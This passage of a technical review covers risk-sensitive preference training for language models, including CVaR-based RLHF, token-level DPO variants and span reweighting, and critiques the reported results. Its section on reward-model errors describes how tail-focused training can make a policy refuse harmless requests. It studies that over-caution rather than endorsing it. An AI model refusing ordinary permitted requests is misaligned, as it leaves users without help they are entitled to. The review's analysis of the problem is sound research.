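ORPO did poorly on safety. Without synthetic data, OLMo trained with ORPO gave 39% to 43% safe answers in the new domain, below the untrained base model's 48%. On news summaries, Llama's win rate with ORPO was at most 57% without synthetic data and 82% with it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how developers adapt a model to the new domain usually matters more than which loss they choose.

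The learning rates complicate the comparison between KTO and DPO. Karouzos and colleagues used 8 × 10⁻⁷ for KTO and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for DPO, which is more than twelve times as high. KTO's developers recommend a KTO rate two to ten times as high as the DPO rate, although Hugging Face advises keeping it below 1 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.1.

Smaller steps may explain why KTO sometimes preserved the gains from supervised training. With synthetic safety data, supervised training alone had brought OLMo to 95.6%. KTO left that score almost unchanged, while DPO lowered it to 63.1%. Summaries also stayed more varied with KTO. After supervised and preference training on Reddit posts alone, Llama's news summaries had a semantic diversity score of 0.41 with KTO, 0.32 with ORPO and 0.24 with DPO, compared with 0.46 before preference training.

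Without supervised training, KTO raised OLMo's safety score from 48% to 76%, a much larger change than DPO's despite the lower learning rate. Smaller steps can't explain this result so easily. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that labelling each answer separately may have helped. But KTO and DPO also differ in their reference points and the shape of their losses, so we can't tell from this result which difference was responsible.

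## Training on the worst outcomes, tested on toxic and negative prompts

Other researchers let the policy generate answers and concentrate training on those with the lowest rewards, whereas KTO reweights labelled answers. This usually improves the worst answers, at least by the measures used in training. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from risk aversion and how much from extra training on difficult prompts.

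### How risk-averse RLHF selects its training answers

Chaudhary and colleagues developed risk-averse RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback that aims to raise CVaR, the average reward over the worst fraction q of answers. Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw 128 prompts and have the current policy write one answer to each.
2. Score every answer with a fixed reward model.
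3. Rank the whole batch by score and keep only the lowest-scoring share.
4. Update the policy on the kept answers with PPO, using the usual KL penalty.
5. Raise β if the kept answers' KL divergence is above a target of 6, and lower it if the divergence is below the target.

The share of answers kept for training starts at 100% and shrinks to q. In the film-review task, q was 40% and training ran for 194 steps. The first 30 steps used the full batch of 128 answers. The number kept then fell steadily, to 90 at step 107 and 52 at step 185. Over the whole run, the policy trained on about 73% of its answers, and only the last ten steps used the final share of 40%.

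Training starts on the full batch because the policy also needs to learn from its successes. Early on, it rarely gives a hostile review's opening a positive continuation. When it does, the continuation gets a high reward, so a filter that kept only the lowest-reward outputs would discard it. Chaudhary and colleagues also start from a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so that some successes occur from the beginning.

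The full-batch phase may not matter much. With one full-batch step instead of 30, the average reward was slightly higher, at 1.62 rather than 1.57. But the share still shrank gradually in that run and was above 90% at step 30, so the result doesn't show what would happen if training began at q.

The KL target is loose because each step can change β by at most about 0.26%. Over 194 steps, β can only move from its initial 0.2 to between about 0.12 and 0.33. The adjustment also uses only the kept answers, so it gives little weight to drift on prompts where the policy already does well.

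The method selects the worst outcomes across all prompts, so it selects hazardous prompts more often. Among the test prompts for the film-review task, 1,806 openings of negative reviews had a sentiment score below −2.8, compared with 16 openings of positive reviews. With one answer per prompt, the method can't distinguish an unlucky answer to a safe prompt from a typical answer to a hazardous one.

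### Results on the worst prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues mainly used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. The policy had to continue film reviews positively and two kinds of web text without toxicity. The web text came from Jigsaw, which consists of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of sentences from pages linked on Reddit. Classifiers supplied the scores, and higher is better in every column. The table covers only the worst prompts, and the ranges are standard deviations over three seeds.

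| Training | Film reviews | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 ± 0.37 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.56 ± 0.08 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 ± 0.51 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The largest gain, 0.72 on film reviews, is also the least certain. It is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence from three seeds. The toxicity gains are smaller but much more consistent, at roughly ten standard errors on Jigsaw and five on RealToxicityPrompts.

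The "worst prompts" also differ between tasks. For film reviews, they are very negative openings, scoring −2.5 or below. For the toxicity tasks, the cutoff is 5. GPT-2's continuations averaged 3.6 across all RealToxicityPrompts test prompts, so this group probably includes a large part of the test set.

Risk-averse training raised perplexity on the film-review task by 7%, from 44.3 to 47.4. Perplexity here measures how well the model predicts positive reviews that people wrote, so it is only an indirect check on the policy's own writing and can miss text that contradicts the prompt. For example, one prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse policy continued "was fantastic and I loved", and the classifier rewarded the positive tone despite the contradiction.

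A test on a larger model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, used only one seed, batches of eight answers and 70% of the training data. To save memory, the researchers used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference model, so the KL penalty pulled GPT-J towards a much weaker model. The table compares this run with a single-seed evaluation of GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model and task | Prompts | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
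|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, film reviews | worst | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | all | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | worst | 2.44 | 2.83 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | all | 4.29 | 4.58 |

Risk-averse training helped most on the worst prompts but raised the average over all prompts too. On film reviews, lowering q from 40% to 30% and then 20% also raised GPT-2's average reward, from 1.57 to 1.74 and then 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 47.5 and then 48.6. The second reduction added almost no reward but raised perplexity about as much as the first.

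### Why the average improved as well

The risk-averse policy's higher average reward is surprising, because ordinary RLHF optimises the average directly. At its optimum, a risk-neutral policy has the highest average reward possible for its KL divergence. Either the ordinary run stopped short of its optimum, or the risk-averse policy drifted further from the reference model. Chaudhary and colleagues compared policies after the same number of steps, without matching their KL divergence, so both explanations are possible. The risk-averse policy's higher perplexity is consistent with more drift.

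The ordinary run may have fallen short simply because it spent much of its training on easy prompts. In the toxicity tasks, 70% of the training texts were non-toxic, compared with half of the test texts. Risk-averse RLHF discards high-scoring answers, which shifts training towards toxic prompts and closer to the test mix. A risk-neutral run that sampled hazardous prompts more often might have achieved the same result. Comparing the two at equal KL divergence would show whether ranking the answers helps beyond changing the mix of prompts.

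### One model for many levels of risk

Risk-averse RLHF fixes q before training, so a developer who wants a strict policy for medical advice and a looser one for fiction has to train two models. Risk-conditioned fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, instead uses a single model that takes q as an input.

The training uses the earlier threshold formula for CVaR, with the reward replaced by G, the reward minus β × log(π / π_ref). The formula gives CVaR when the threshold η takes its best value, so training adjusts η towards that value after every answer. It raises η by 1 unit if the answer's G is above η and lowers it by 1/q − 1 units if G is below. At q = 0.2 the decrease is 4 units, so the increases and decreases balance when one answer in five falls below the threshold. A small network learns to predict η from the prompt and q, so different prompts can have different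 thresholds.

Apart from a correction for the KL term, the policy update gives each answer the weight η − (1/q) × max(0, η − G). If η is 1 and q is 0.2, an answer with G = 0.5 gets a weight of 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5, and every answer with G of at least 1 gets a weight of 1, so excellent answers get no more weight than adequate ones. Each step uses eight prompts and 32 answers per prompt, so the method can compare answers to the same prompt, which risk-averse RLHF cannot do.

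The model receives q through its parameters. The original weights stay frozen, and five small sets of weights are added to each attention layer. These layers combine information from different tokens. A gating network turns q into five proportions that sum to one, which determine how much of each set to mix in. For Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% to the parameter count. Stating q in words in the prompt worked less well.

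An ablation with only one added set serves as a control, because the gate has nothing to mix and q cannot affect the answers. On a task that scores the harmfulness of answers to dangerous questions, this version scored 7.3 on the worst fifth of answers, compared with 8.5 for the version with five sets. Part of the difference may be because the one-set version has fewer trainable parameters.

### Results at risk levels outside the training set

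Liu and colleagues trained with q at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested at the values in between. They sampled 64 answers per prompt and computed CVaR separately for each prompt, so their scores are not comparable with those of Chaudhary and colleagues. The table gives results for the harmfulness task, where a higher score is safer. The fixed policies come from risk-averse RLHF at a single q.

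| Policy | Pythia-70M, q = 0.2 | q = 0.8 | Pythia-2.8B, q = 0.2 | q = 0.8 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, q = 0.2 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | −2.78 | −2.33 | −2.70 | −2.26 |
| Fixed at q = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 5.62 | 8.79 | 5.68 | 8.86 |
| Fixed at q = 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 5.80 | 9.15 | 5.86 | 9.21 |
| Fixed at q = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 8.53 | 9.19 | 8.59 | 9.25 |
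| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 8.61 | 9.38 | 8.68 | 9.44 |

The single risk-conditioned model nearly matches policies trained separately for each test level. To check the reward model, Liu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B compare answers from the Pythia-70M versions. The separately trained policies won between 49% and 56% of comparisons with the risk-conditioned model.

However, the policy fixed at q = 0.1 also does well at every level. On Pythia-70M, its score is within 0.06 of the risk-conditioned model's, and the standard deviations are about 0.2, so a developer would gain little from changing q. The case for an adjustable model is stronger on film reviews. At q = 0.8, the risk-conditioned model scores 0.90 and the policy fixed at q = 0.1 scores 0.79, though the spread between seeds is again about 0.2.

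The larger models' scores differ from those of Pythia-70M by nearly constant amounts. On the harmfulness task, all 20 scores of the fixed policies are exactly 0.05 higher on Pythia-2.8B than on Pythia-70M. On Llama, 18 of the 20 are 0.11 higher and the other two are 0.12 higher. The Pythia-2.8B scores for film reviews and toxicity are also shifted by constants, 0.01 and 0.005 respectively. Separate training runs on models of such different sizes should not agree this closely, particularly when scores vary much more between seeds.

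Some film-review scores are impossible as described. The Pythia-70M policy fixed at q = 0.9 has CVaR scores of 0.69 at q = 0.6 and 0.89 at q = 0.8. If both were correct, the answers between those two levels would average (0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69) / 0.2 = 1.49, but the score is a probability of positive sentiment and cannot exceed 1. The method is reasonable in principle, but until someone reproduces these tables, they are not good evidence that it works or that it scales to 8 billion parameters.

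Developers would still have to choose q even if the control were reliable. Liu and colleagues find no accepted procedure for choosing it in other fields that use CVaR, though studies of energy systems often use values from 0.01 to 0.1. They also warn that users could raise q to make a model less cautious, and recommend limiting q to a tested range in high-stakes uses.

### Spreading the weight across bad outcomes

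Spectral risk measures include options between the mean and CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues compared several of them in their version of safe RLHF, which matches a policy's harm scores against the reference model's, rank by rank.

With costs ranked from u = 0 (mildest) to u = 1 (worst), linear weighting uses 2u, power weighting uses 3u², and exponential weighting is proportional to exp(3u). The CVaR version counts only the worst tenth of costs.

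They trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. The baseline was original safe RLHF, which limits only average cost. The safe-answer column uses the cost model from training. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini compared the policies' answers on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in their training. The remaining comparisons were ties.

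| Weighting | Weight on the worst tenth | Safe answers | Helpfulness against safe RLHF | HarmBench wins and losses against safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 92% | similar | 38% and 40% |
| Linear | 19% | 94% | lower | 34% and 29% |
| Power | 27% | 96% | similar | 30% and 21% |
| Exponential | 27% | 96% | similar | 28% and 20% |
| CVaR | 100% | 97% | lower | 29% and 25% |

The CVaR version gave 3% unsafe answers, compared with 7% for safe RLHF. Its cost was lower than safe RLHF's in the worst tenth of answers but higher on average, and both differences were several times the spread between seeds. This is clearer evidence of risk aversion than the results for risk-averse RLHF, because the tail improved while the mean got worse.

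Power and exponential weighting look like the best compromise. They kept most of the gain in safe answers without a visible loss of helpfulness. They also had the clearest advantage on HarmBench, where the CVaR version's advantage was within the noise.

The new method also uses a different training algorithm from safe RLHF, so the uniform version is a fairer baseline for judging the effect of the weights. The uniform version's share of safe answers varied by 5 percentage points across only three seeds, as much as its gap to the CVaR version. The method also sampled only two answers per prompt and pooled costs across prompts.

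Another option is to limit the probability of an unacceptable answer. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies this idea, called a chance constraint, to fine-tuning.

### Finding failures that have become rare

All these methods learn from failures that appear in ordinary samples, and these become rarer as training succeeds. If a policy fails once in a thousand answers, a batch of 128 contains no failures 88% of the time. Ranking the batch still produces a "worst" 20%, but those answers may be acceptable.

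Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to find the failures. Their method, RePULSe, aims to sample from a distribution proportional to

π(y | x) × exp(κ × r(x, y)), with κ below 0.

This is the unfavourable distribution Q from the worst-case form of exponential utility. It favours answers that have low rewards but that the policy might still give. Each training step then does the following:

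1. Sample answers from the policy and update it with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Sample answers from the second model, and reweight them to correct for its imperfect match to the target distribution.
3. Lower the policy's probability of giving those answers.
4. Update the second model, since the policy's remaining weaknesses have changed.

The third step corresponds to increasing a risk-averse exponential utility. The gradient of this utility is 1/κ times the average gradient of log π over this distribution, so when κ is negative, increasing the utility means lowering the probability of the sampled answers. RePULSe therefore combines the ordinary objective with this utility, and uses the second model to estimate the risk-averse part from more relevant samples.

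In a small experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2 to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of a swear word exactly. Ordinary methods reduced that probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe continued to reduce it with almost the same average reward.

They then trained SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a strict cutoff. All methods had the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates. It still achieved a better balance between average KL-penalised reward and the rate of bad outputs, particularly when that rate was low. It also seemed to resist an attack that appends optimised tokens to a prompt, although that test used only ten prompts.

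RePULSe's advantage depends on the policy being close to the end of training. The main experiments used strong KL penalties so that training would converge quickly. With weaker penalties, RePULSe fell far behind ordinary methods that made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues think it would eventually overtake them, but lacked the computing power to check. The second model also creates a risk, because a capable version would be a model trained to produce harmful text.

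### Errors in the reward model and over-caution

Concentrating on the tail magnifies some errors in the reward model. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) points out that CVaR can multiply the weight of a low-reward outcome by up to 1/q, even when that reward is low only because someone corrupted the preference data. Suppose every answer deserves a reward of 1, but the reward model gives 1% of them −10. The mean falls by 0.11, while CVaR falls by 1.1 at q = 0.1 and by 2.2 at q = 0.05. The policy then learns to avoid harmless answers. The paper proposes an algorithm with a theoretical guarantee against such corruption, proved first for linear rewards.

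The opposite error, in which the reward model gives a dangerous answer a high score, may be worse for safety, because the answer never enters the tail and CVaR training does not correct it. Lowering q makes the selection stricter only about harms that the reward model already scores low. Searching for low-reward answers with a second model has the same limitation.

Over-caution is hard to see in the toxicity tests, because a bland or evasive continuation can score as well as a useful one. Chittepu and colleagues' CVaR version was less helpful, which suggests that over-caution is a real problem. A direct test would measure how often a policy refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. This test is most important for pooled methods, because they can miss damage on harmless prompts.

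The models in the more reliable experiments are also small, with at most 3 billion parameters apart from the single GPT-J run, and many of them failed often. Qwen2.5-3B gave unsafe answers to 45% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, so even small batches contained many failures. A model that starts out much safer produces fewer failures to train on. Zhao and colleagues expect this to make their own method harder to use too, because the second model would have little to learn from.

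## Token-level risk in DPO, tested on dialogue prompts

Token-level methods measure how far the policy departs from the reference model at each token, whereas the risk-averse methods tested on toxic prompts target the worst answers. Suppose two policies each write 100 tokens. The first has a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.05 at every token, and the second has 0.01 at 98 tokens and 2 at the other two. Both average about 0.05 per token, but the second policy departs much further from the reference model at two tokens, which might be where the answer gives a drug dose or chooses a step in a proof.

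### Token-level DPO, the risk-neutral baseline

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's divergence from the reference model grew faster on rejected answers than on preferred ones. Their method, TDPO, adds a KL term for each token to control this.

The derivation treats each token as a decision. Let s be the prompt and the tokens written so far, and let Q(s, z) be the expected reward if the next token is z and the reference model writes the rest. The advantage of z is Q(s, z) minus the average of Q over the reference model's possible next tokens. Maximising the average advantage minus β times the KL divergence at that step gives

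π*(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) × exp(Q(s, z) / β) / Z(s).

Unlike DPO's Z(x), Z(s) depends on the tokens already written, which differ between the answers, but it cancels within each advantage:

advantage of z = β log(π*(z | s) / π_ref(z | s)) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π*) at s.

Adding up the advantages along an answer gives its reward, apart from a constant for the prompt. Write D(y) for the sum of the KL divergences at every position in answer y. The loss for a pair is then

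−log σ(βΔ − β[D(y_l) − D(y_w)]).

This KL divergence averages over the reference model's tokens, so it is large when the policy gives little probability to tokens that the reference model would use. The optimum also differs from DPO's, because Q is calculated as if the reference model finished the answer.

The loss falls when D(y_w) rises, so minimising it has the unwanted effect of encouraging drift on preferred answers. Zeng and colleagues' other version, TDPO₂, applies a stop-gradient to D(y_w), so its value still enters the loss but contributes no gradient. TDPO₂ also multiplies the whole KL difference by a weight α. With β = 0.1, α = 0.5, Δ = 20, D(y_l) = 12 and D(y_w) = 8, the number inside σ is 1.8, compared with 2 in DPO. The pair therefore gets a slightly larger update, part of which reduces drift on the rejected answer.

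On film reviews with GPT-2 Large, both versions earned more reward than DPO at a given KL divergence. The reward was hard to improve when α was 1 or higher, so Zeng and colleagues chose 0.5. They then trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpful–harmless dialogues and measured entropy, which indicates how varied the policy's answers are, and accuracy relative to the preferred answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Entropy |
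|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| DPO derived from the forward KL divergence | 54.7% | 4.71 |
| TDPO₁ (no stop-gradient) | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.3% | 4.92 |

### Replacing the average with a nested risk measure

TDPO is risk-neutral because it averages over possible next tokens. Risk-aware DPO (Ra-DPO), which Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, replaces that average with a risk measure Φ, such as CVaR or exponential utility.

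The measure is nested, meaning it applies Φ at every step, whereas risk-averse RLHF applies CVaR once to finished answers. Nesting is more conservative. Suppose the reward is the number of heads in two coin tosses and q is 0.5. The four equally likely rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so ordinary CVaR is the average of the lowest two, or 0.5. Nested CVaR starts from the last toss. If the first toss is a head, the worse half of the outcomes gives a reward of 1, and if it is a tail, 0. The worse half of those two values is 0, so the nested CVaR is 0.

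The derivation then follows TDPO's. The optimal policy has the same form, with a risk-aware Q, and the advantage becomes Q(s, z) minus Φ of Q over the possible next tokens. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to Φ, so Z(s) cancels again. Define the sequential risk ratio of an answer as

R(y) = sum over positions of Φ[log(π_ref(z | s) / π(z | s))], with z drawn from the reference model.

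The basic version, Ra-DPO₁, has the loss

−log σ(βΔ − β[R(y_l) − R(y_w)]).

Ra-DPO₂ multiplies the bracket by α and applies a stop-gradient to R(y_w), as TDPO₂ does with D(y_w). Ra-DPO₁ has no stop-gradient, so it rewards larger tail departures on preferred answers, which is odd for a risk-averse loss. A separate parameter, μ, sets how strongly Φ emphasises the tail.

Two steps in the published derivation need care. The recursion averages over the next token before applying Φ, so Φ receives a fixed number and has no effect. The loss follows only if Φ acts directly on the spread of Q over next tokens, as it does later in the proof. The proof also replaces −Φ(X) with Φ(−X). This is correct for an average, but with CVaR it is correct only if Φ switches from averaging the lowest values to averaging the highest.

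### A vocabulary of three tokens

Suppose the policy has almost stopped using one of three possible next tokens.

| Token | Reference model | Policy | log(π_ref / π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | 0.59 | −0.17 |
| no | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| perhaps | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 |

TDPO uses the mean log-ratio, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, which is 0.5 × (−0.17) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.15. CVaR with q = 0.2 uses only the worst fifth of that probability, made up of all the weight on "perhaps" and a quarter of the weight on "no". The result is (0.1 × 2.30 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.2 = 1.15, nearly eight times the mean. If Φ took the lowest values instead, the result would be −0.17, and the loss would respond to the token that gained probability.

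| Risk measure at this step | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Mean, as in TDPO | 0.15 |
| CVaR, q = 0.99 | 0.15 |
| CVaR, q = 0.95 | 0.16 |
| CVaR, q = 0.2 | 1.15 |
| Exponential utility of the log-ratio, κ = 5 | 1.84 |
| CVaR, q = 0.05 | 2.30 |

Zhang and colleagues set μ between 0.95 and 0.99 for CVaR. Under the formula in their appendix, μ = 0.95 means q = 0.05, so the penalty depends only on the tokens that lost most. If μ is instead the tail fraction, Ra-DPO is almost identical to TDPO. The paper's equations don't make clear which meaning the experiments used.

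In either case, the tail covers alternative tokens at one position. Ra-DPO then adds up the positions with equal weight, so it does not single out the few positions in an answer where drift is greatest. At q = 1, it would give the even and uneven policies from the start of this section almost the same penalty.

### Results on film reviews and dialogues

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews, and Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B on the helpful–harmless dialogues. They tracked reward accuracy (the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward) and sequential KL divergence on preferred and rejected answers.

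On film reviews, Ra-DPO₁ matched or exceeded TDPO's accuracy with less drift. In the dialogue tests, α ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 for both TDPO₂ and Ra-DPO₂. Ra-DPO₂ almost always had higher accuracy and lower KL divergence, and it reduced drift most when α was small.

In the repeated runs, which used Pythia-1.4B, α = 0.5 and three seeds per method, Ra-DPO₂ was about as accurate as TDPO₂, but its accuracy was steadier and its KL divergence was still lower. The reduction in drift therefore looks more reliable than the gain in accuracy. It would also be expected, because the Ra-DPO₂ loss penalises departures from the reference model more heavily. However, the KL divergence was measured on text in the dataset, not on the policy's own answers, where users would see drift.

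Reward accuracy is also a weak guide to quality, as the earlier sweep of β on Mistral showed, so comparing generated answers on AlpacaEval is more informative. The table gives length-controlled win rates for policies trained on the dialogues.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 44.7% |
| KTO | 50.2% |
| PPO, offline variant | 51.9% |
| TDPO₂ | 52.2% |
| TDPO₁ | 53.0% |
| Ra-DPO₁ | 53.9% |
| Ra-DPO₂ | 55.7% |

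The table's caption gives the opponent as GPT-4 Turbo, while the main text gives it as oasst-pythia-12b, a much weaker open chat model. The appendix supports the text, attributing the wins, ties and losses to oasst-pythia-12b. That opponent is also far more plausible, since Llama 3 8B trained with DPO won only about 40% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and the Pythia models tested are much smaller. The paper's remark that most of these methods outperform GPT-4 Turbo is therefore almost certainly wrong. The phrase "based on" could also mean that oasst-pythia-12b was the judge, which would make the scores much weaker evidence.

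Ra-DPO₂ leads the better TDPO version by 2.7 points. The paper gives uncertainties of about half a point, but an ordinary win rate near 50% on roughly 800 prompts has a sampling error of nearly 2 points. Using the same prompts for every method reduces the error in the difference, so this small lead may be real.

### Would a different β or KL weight do the same?

Every method that uses β was run with β = 0.1, so the experiments cannot show whether DPO or TDPO would match Ra-DPO at a better setting. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with DPO from 34.8% to 41.7% by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01. That 6.9-point gain is more than twice Ra-DPO₂'s lead over TDPO₁, although it comes from a different model and dataset.

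The learning rate may also have hurt the DPO baseline. Zhang and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for every method, while Zhu and colleagues chose 5 × 10⁻⁷ or 7 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO after a search. Zhang and colleagues' DPO policy tended to write long answers, a common sign of over-optimisation, although smaller models often tolerate larger learning rates. When Zhu and colleagues trained DPO until its loss converged, its win rate fell from 41.7% to 30.7%, almost exactly its starting value. A method that adds a second limit on drift will look better when compared with an over-optimised baseline.

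Zhu and colleagues also found little difference between TDPO and a tuned DPO. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, with two sets of preference labels, TDPO scored 40.7% and 41.3%, against 41.7% and 40.8% for DPO. Zhang and colleagues had reported TDPO about 8 points ahead of DPO. But Zhu and colleagues used a weight of only 0.01 on TDPO's KL term, which makes it nearly the same loss as DPO, so their result is little evidence of how TDPO performs at α = 0.5.

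Replacing the KL term with CVaR changes the strength of the penalty as well as its form. In the three-token example, TDPO₂ would need an α of about 3.9 to match the size of Ra-DPO₂'s penalty at α = 0.5 and q = 0.2, but the α sweep covers only a threefold change, from 0.3 to 0.9. Ra-DPO reduced drift most at small α, which is consistent with a stronger penalty explaining the reduction, since extra strength should matter most where the penalty is weakest.

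However, Zeng and colleagues found that large values of α made the reward hard to improve, whereas Ra-DPO kept its accuracy. If the experiments did use a narrow tail, it may be better to concentrate the penalty on a few abandoned tokens than to raise it for every token. To test this, researchers would have to tune β and α separately for DPO, TDPO and Ra-DPO, then compare the policies at equal KL divergence on their own answers.

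Other methods vary training strength by token without using a risk measure. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) describes SparsePO, which learns masks that control where the reward and the KL penalty apply. TGDPO first trains an ordinary DPO model, then scales β for each token using that model's implicit reward. It beat DPO by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 across three instruction-tuned models. Its derivation drops a term that depends on the earlier tokens, on the grounds that an offset cannot change which policy maximises the preference probability. This holds for a single pair, but across many pairs an offset changes the target margin, as γ does in SimPO.

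### Drift is a different risk from harm

Ra-DPO's risk measure acts on probability ratios and does not use a harm score. Unlike risk-averse RLHF, the method does not aim to make harmful answers rarer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be fully effective for harmful content or toxicity. For those tasks, they recommend adding risk measures to methods such as safe RLHF, which model harm separately.

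Reducing drift can conflict with safety. Suppose the reference model begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and training should reverse these proportions. The reversal gives "Sure" a log-ratio of 2.20 and the step a KL divergence of 1.76, while leaving the dangerous behaviour unchanged keeps both at zero. The risk term in Ra-DPO₂ therefore works against the improvement, although the preference labels may still outweigh it.

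Zhang and colleagues say they are concerned that a policy far from its reference model loses some of its ability to reason and make decisions. The concern is reasonable, but their experiments don't test reasoning separately. Lower KL divergence is at best indirect evidence that the policy kept those abilities.

### Reweighting difficult parts of an answer

Distributionally robust token optimisation (DRTO) does single out parts of an answer, and its developers tested it on reasoning. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, built it on reinforced token optimisation (RTO), a form of PPO that also gives a reward at each token. That reward comes from the log-ratio between a DPO-trained model and the reference model. Each DRTO update has four steps:

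1. The policy writes a batch of answers.
2. The algorithm cuts each answer into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, placing the cuts at tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 5%.
3. It averages the PPO loss within each span.
4. It gives spans with a higher loss more weight and updates the policy.

The PPO loss is high where the text is worse than the policy's usual continuation, so the reweighting emphasises the weaker parts of answers. The method cuts the text at uncertain tokens because these often mark a new step in the reasoning.

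The KL version of DRTO makes each weight proportional to exp(η × span loss), with η limited so that the weights stay within a KL divergence of 0.01 from their starting values. This is the worst-case form of exponential utility, applied to spans. The χ² version minimises the average span loss plus √0.1 (about 0.32) times the standard deviation. Both versions change the weights only mildly. A span whose loss is one standard deviation above average counts about 32% more in the χ² version and, if losses are roughly normal, about 14% more in the KL version.

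Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on maths problems and Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The first five rows below are for Llama and the rest are for Qwen.

| Benchmark | Supervised training | RTO | DRTO, KL | DRTO, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 61.4 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K with a step-by-step prompt | 64.8 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 63.6 | 66.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
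| MATH-500, competition problems | 17.4 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 24.8 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| HumanEval | 84.8 | 87.8 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| MBPP, short Python tasks | 69.4 | 60.6 | 70.2 | 69.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, competitive programming | 40.5 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 40.0 |

DRTO's advantage over RTO on programming comes mostly from avoiding damage that RTO caused. On MBPP and LiveCodeBench, both versions of DRTO score close to the supervised model, while RTO scores below it. On HumanEval, the χ² version solves only one more problem than RTO. The gains on GSM8K are larger and exceed sampling error, but each method was trained only once.

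As with Ra-DPO, part of the gain may come from the strength of the KL penalty. In the maths runs, β started at 0.005 for DRTO and 0.01 for RTO, and DRTO also collected twice as many answers between rounds of updates. In the GSM8K ablations, the χ² and KL versions of DRTO scored 77.7 and 76.8 without the division into spans, and 77.4 and 77.0 without the token-level reward. All four variants beat RTO by about 4 points, so neither component explains most of the improvement on GSM8K. The cause could be the reweighting that the variants share, or the differences in settings.

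Spans seem more useful on MATH-500, where they raised the χ² version's score from 18.6 to 22.4 but the KL version's by only 0.2 points. With 500 problems, the difference between two scores has a sampling error of about 2.5 points. When Jin and colleagues both trained and tested on GSM8K, RTO scored 80.2 and the two DRTO versions scored 80.1 and 79.8. This fits their claim that DRTO helps mainly when test problems differ from the training data. An RTO run with DRTO's β and batch settings would show how much of that help comes from the reweighting.

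## Risk-seeking training, tested on easy and hard reasoning prompts

In maths and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right. A developer can then sample many answers and keep one that passes, so a wrong answer wastes only some computing time, while a rare correct one can be very valuable. Risk-seeking training suits this setting because it gives extra weight to the best outcomes. The training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no preference judgements between answers. Strictly speaking, this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and not preference optimisation, but it raises the same questions about risk and the KL penalty.

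### How training can reduce success over many tries

Accuracy on a single try is called pass@1. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is pass@k. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 and pass@32 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves an easier problem 30% of the time and a harder one 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 17.5%. Its average pass@32 is about 90%, because in 32 tries it almost always solves the easier problem at least once and has an 81% chance of solving the harder one. If training raises its success rate on the easier problem to 95% but lowers it on the harder one to zero, average pass@1 rises to 47.5% and average pass@32 falls to 50%.

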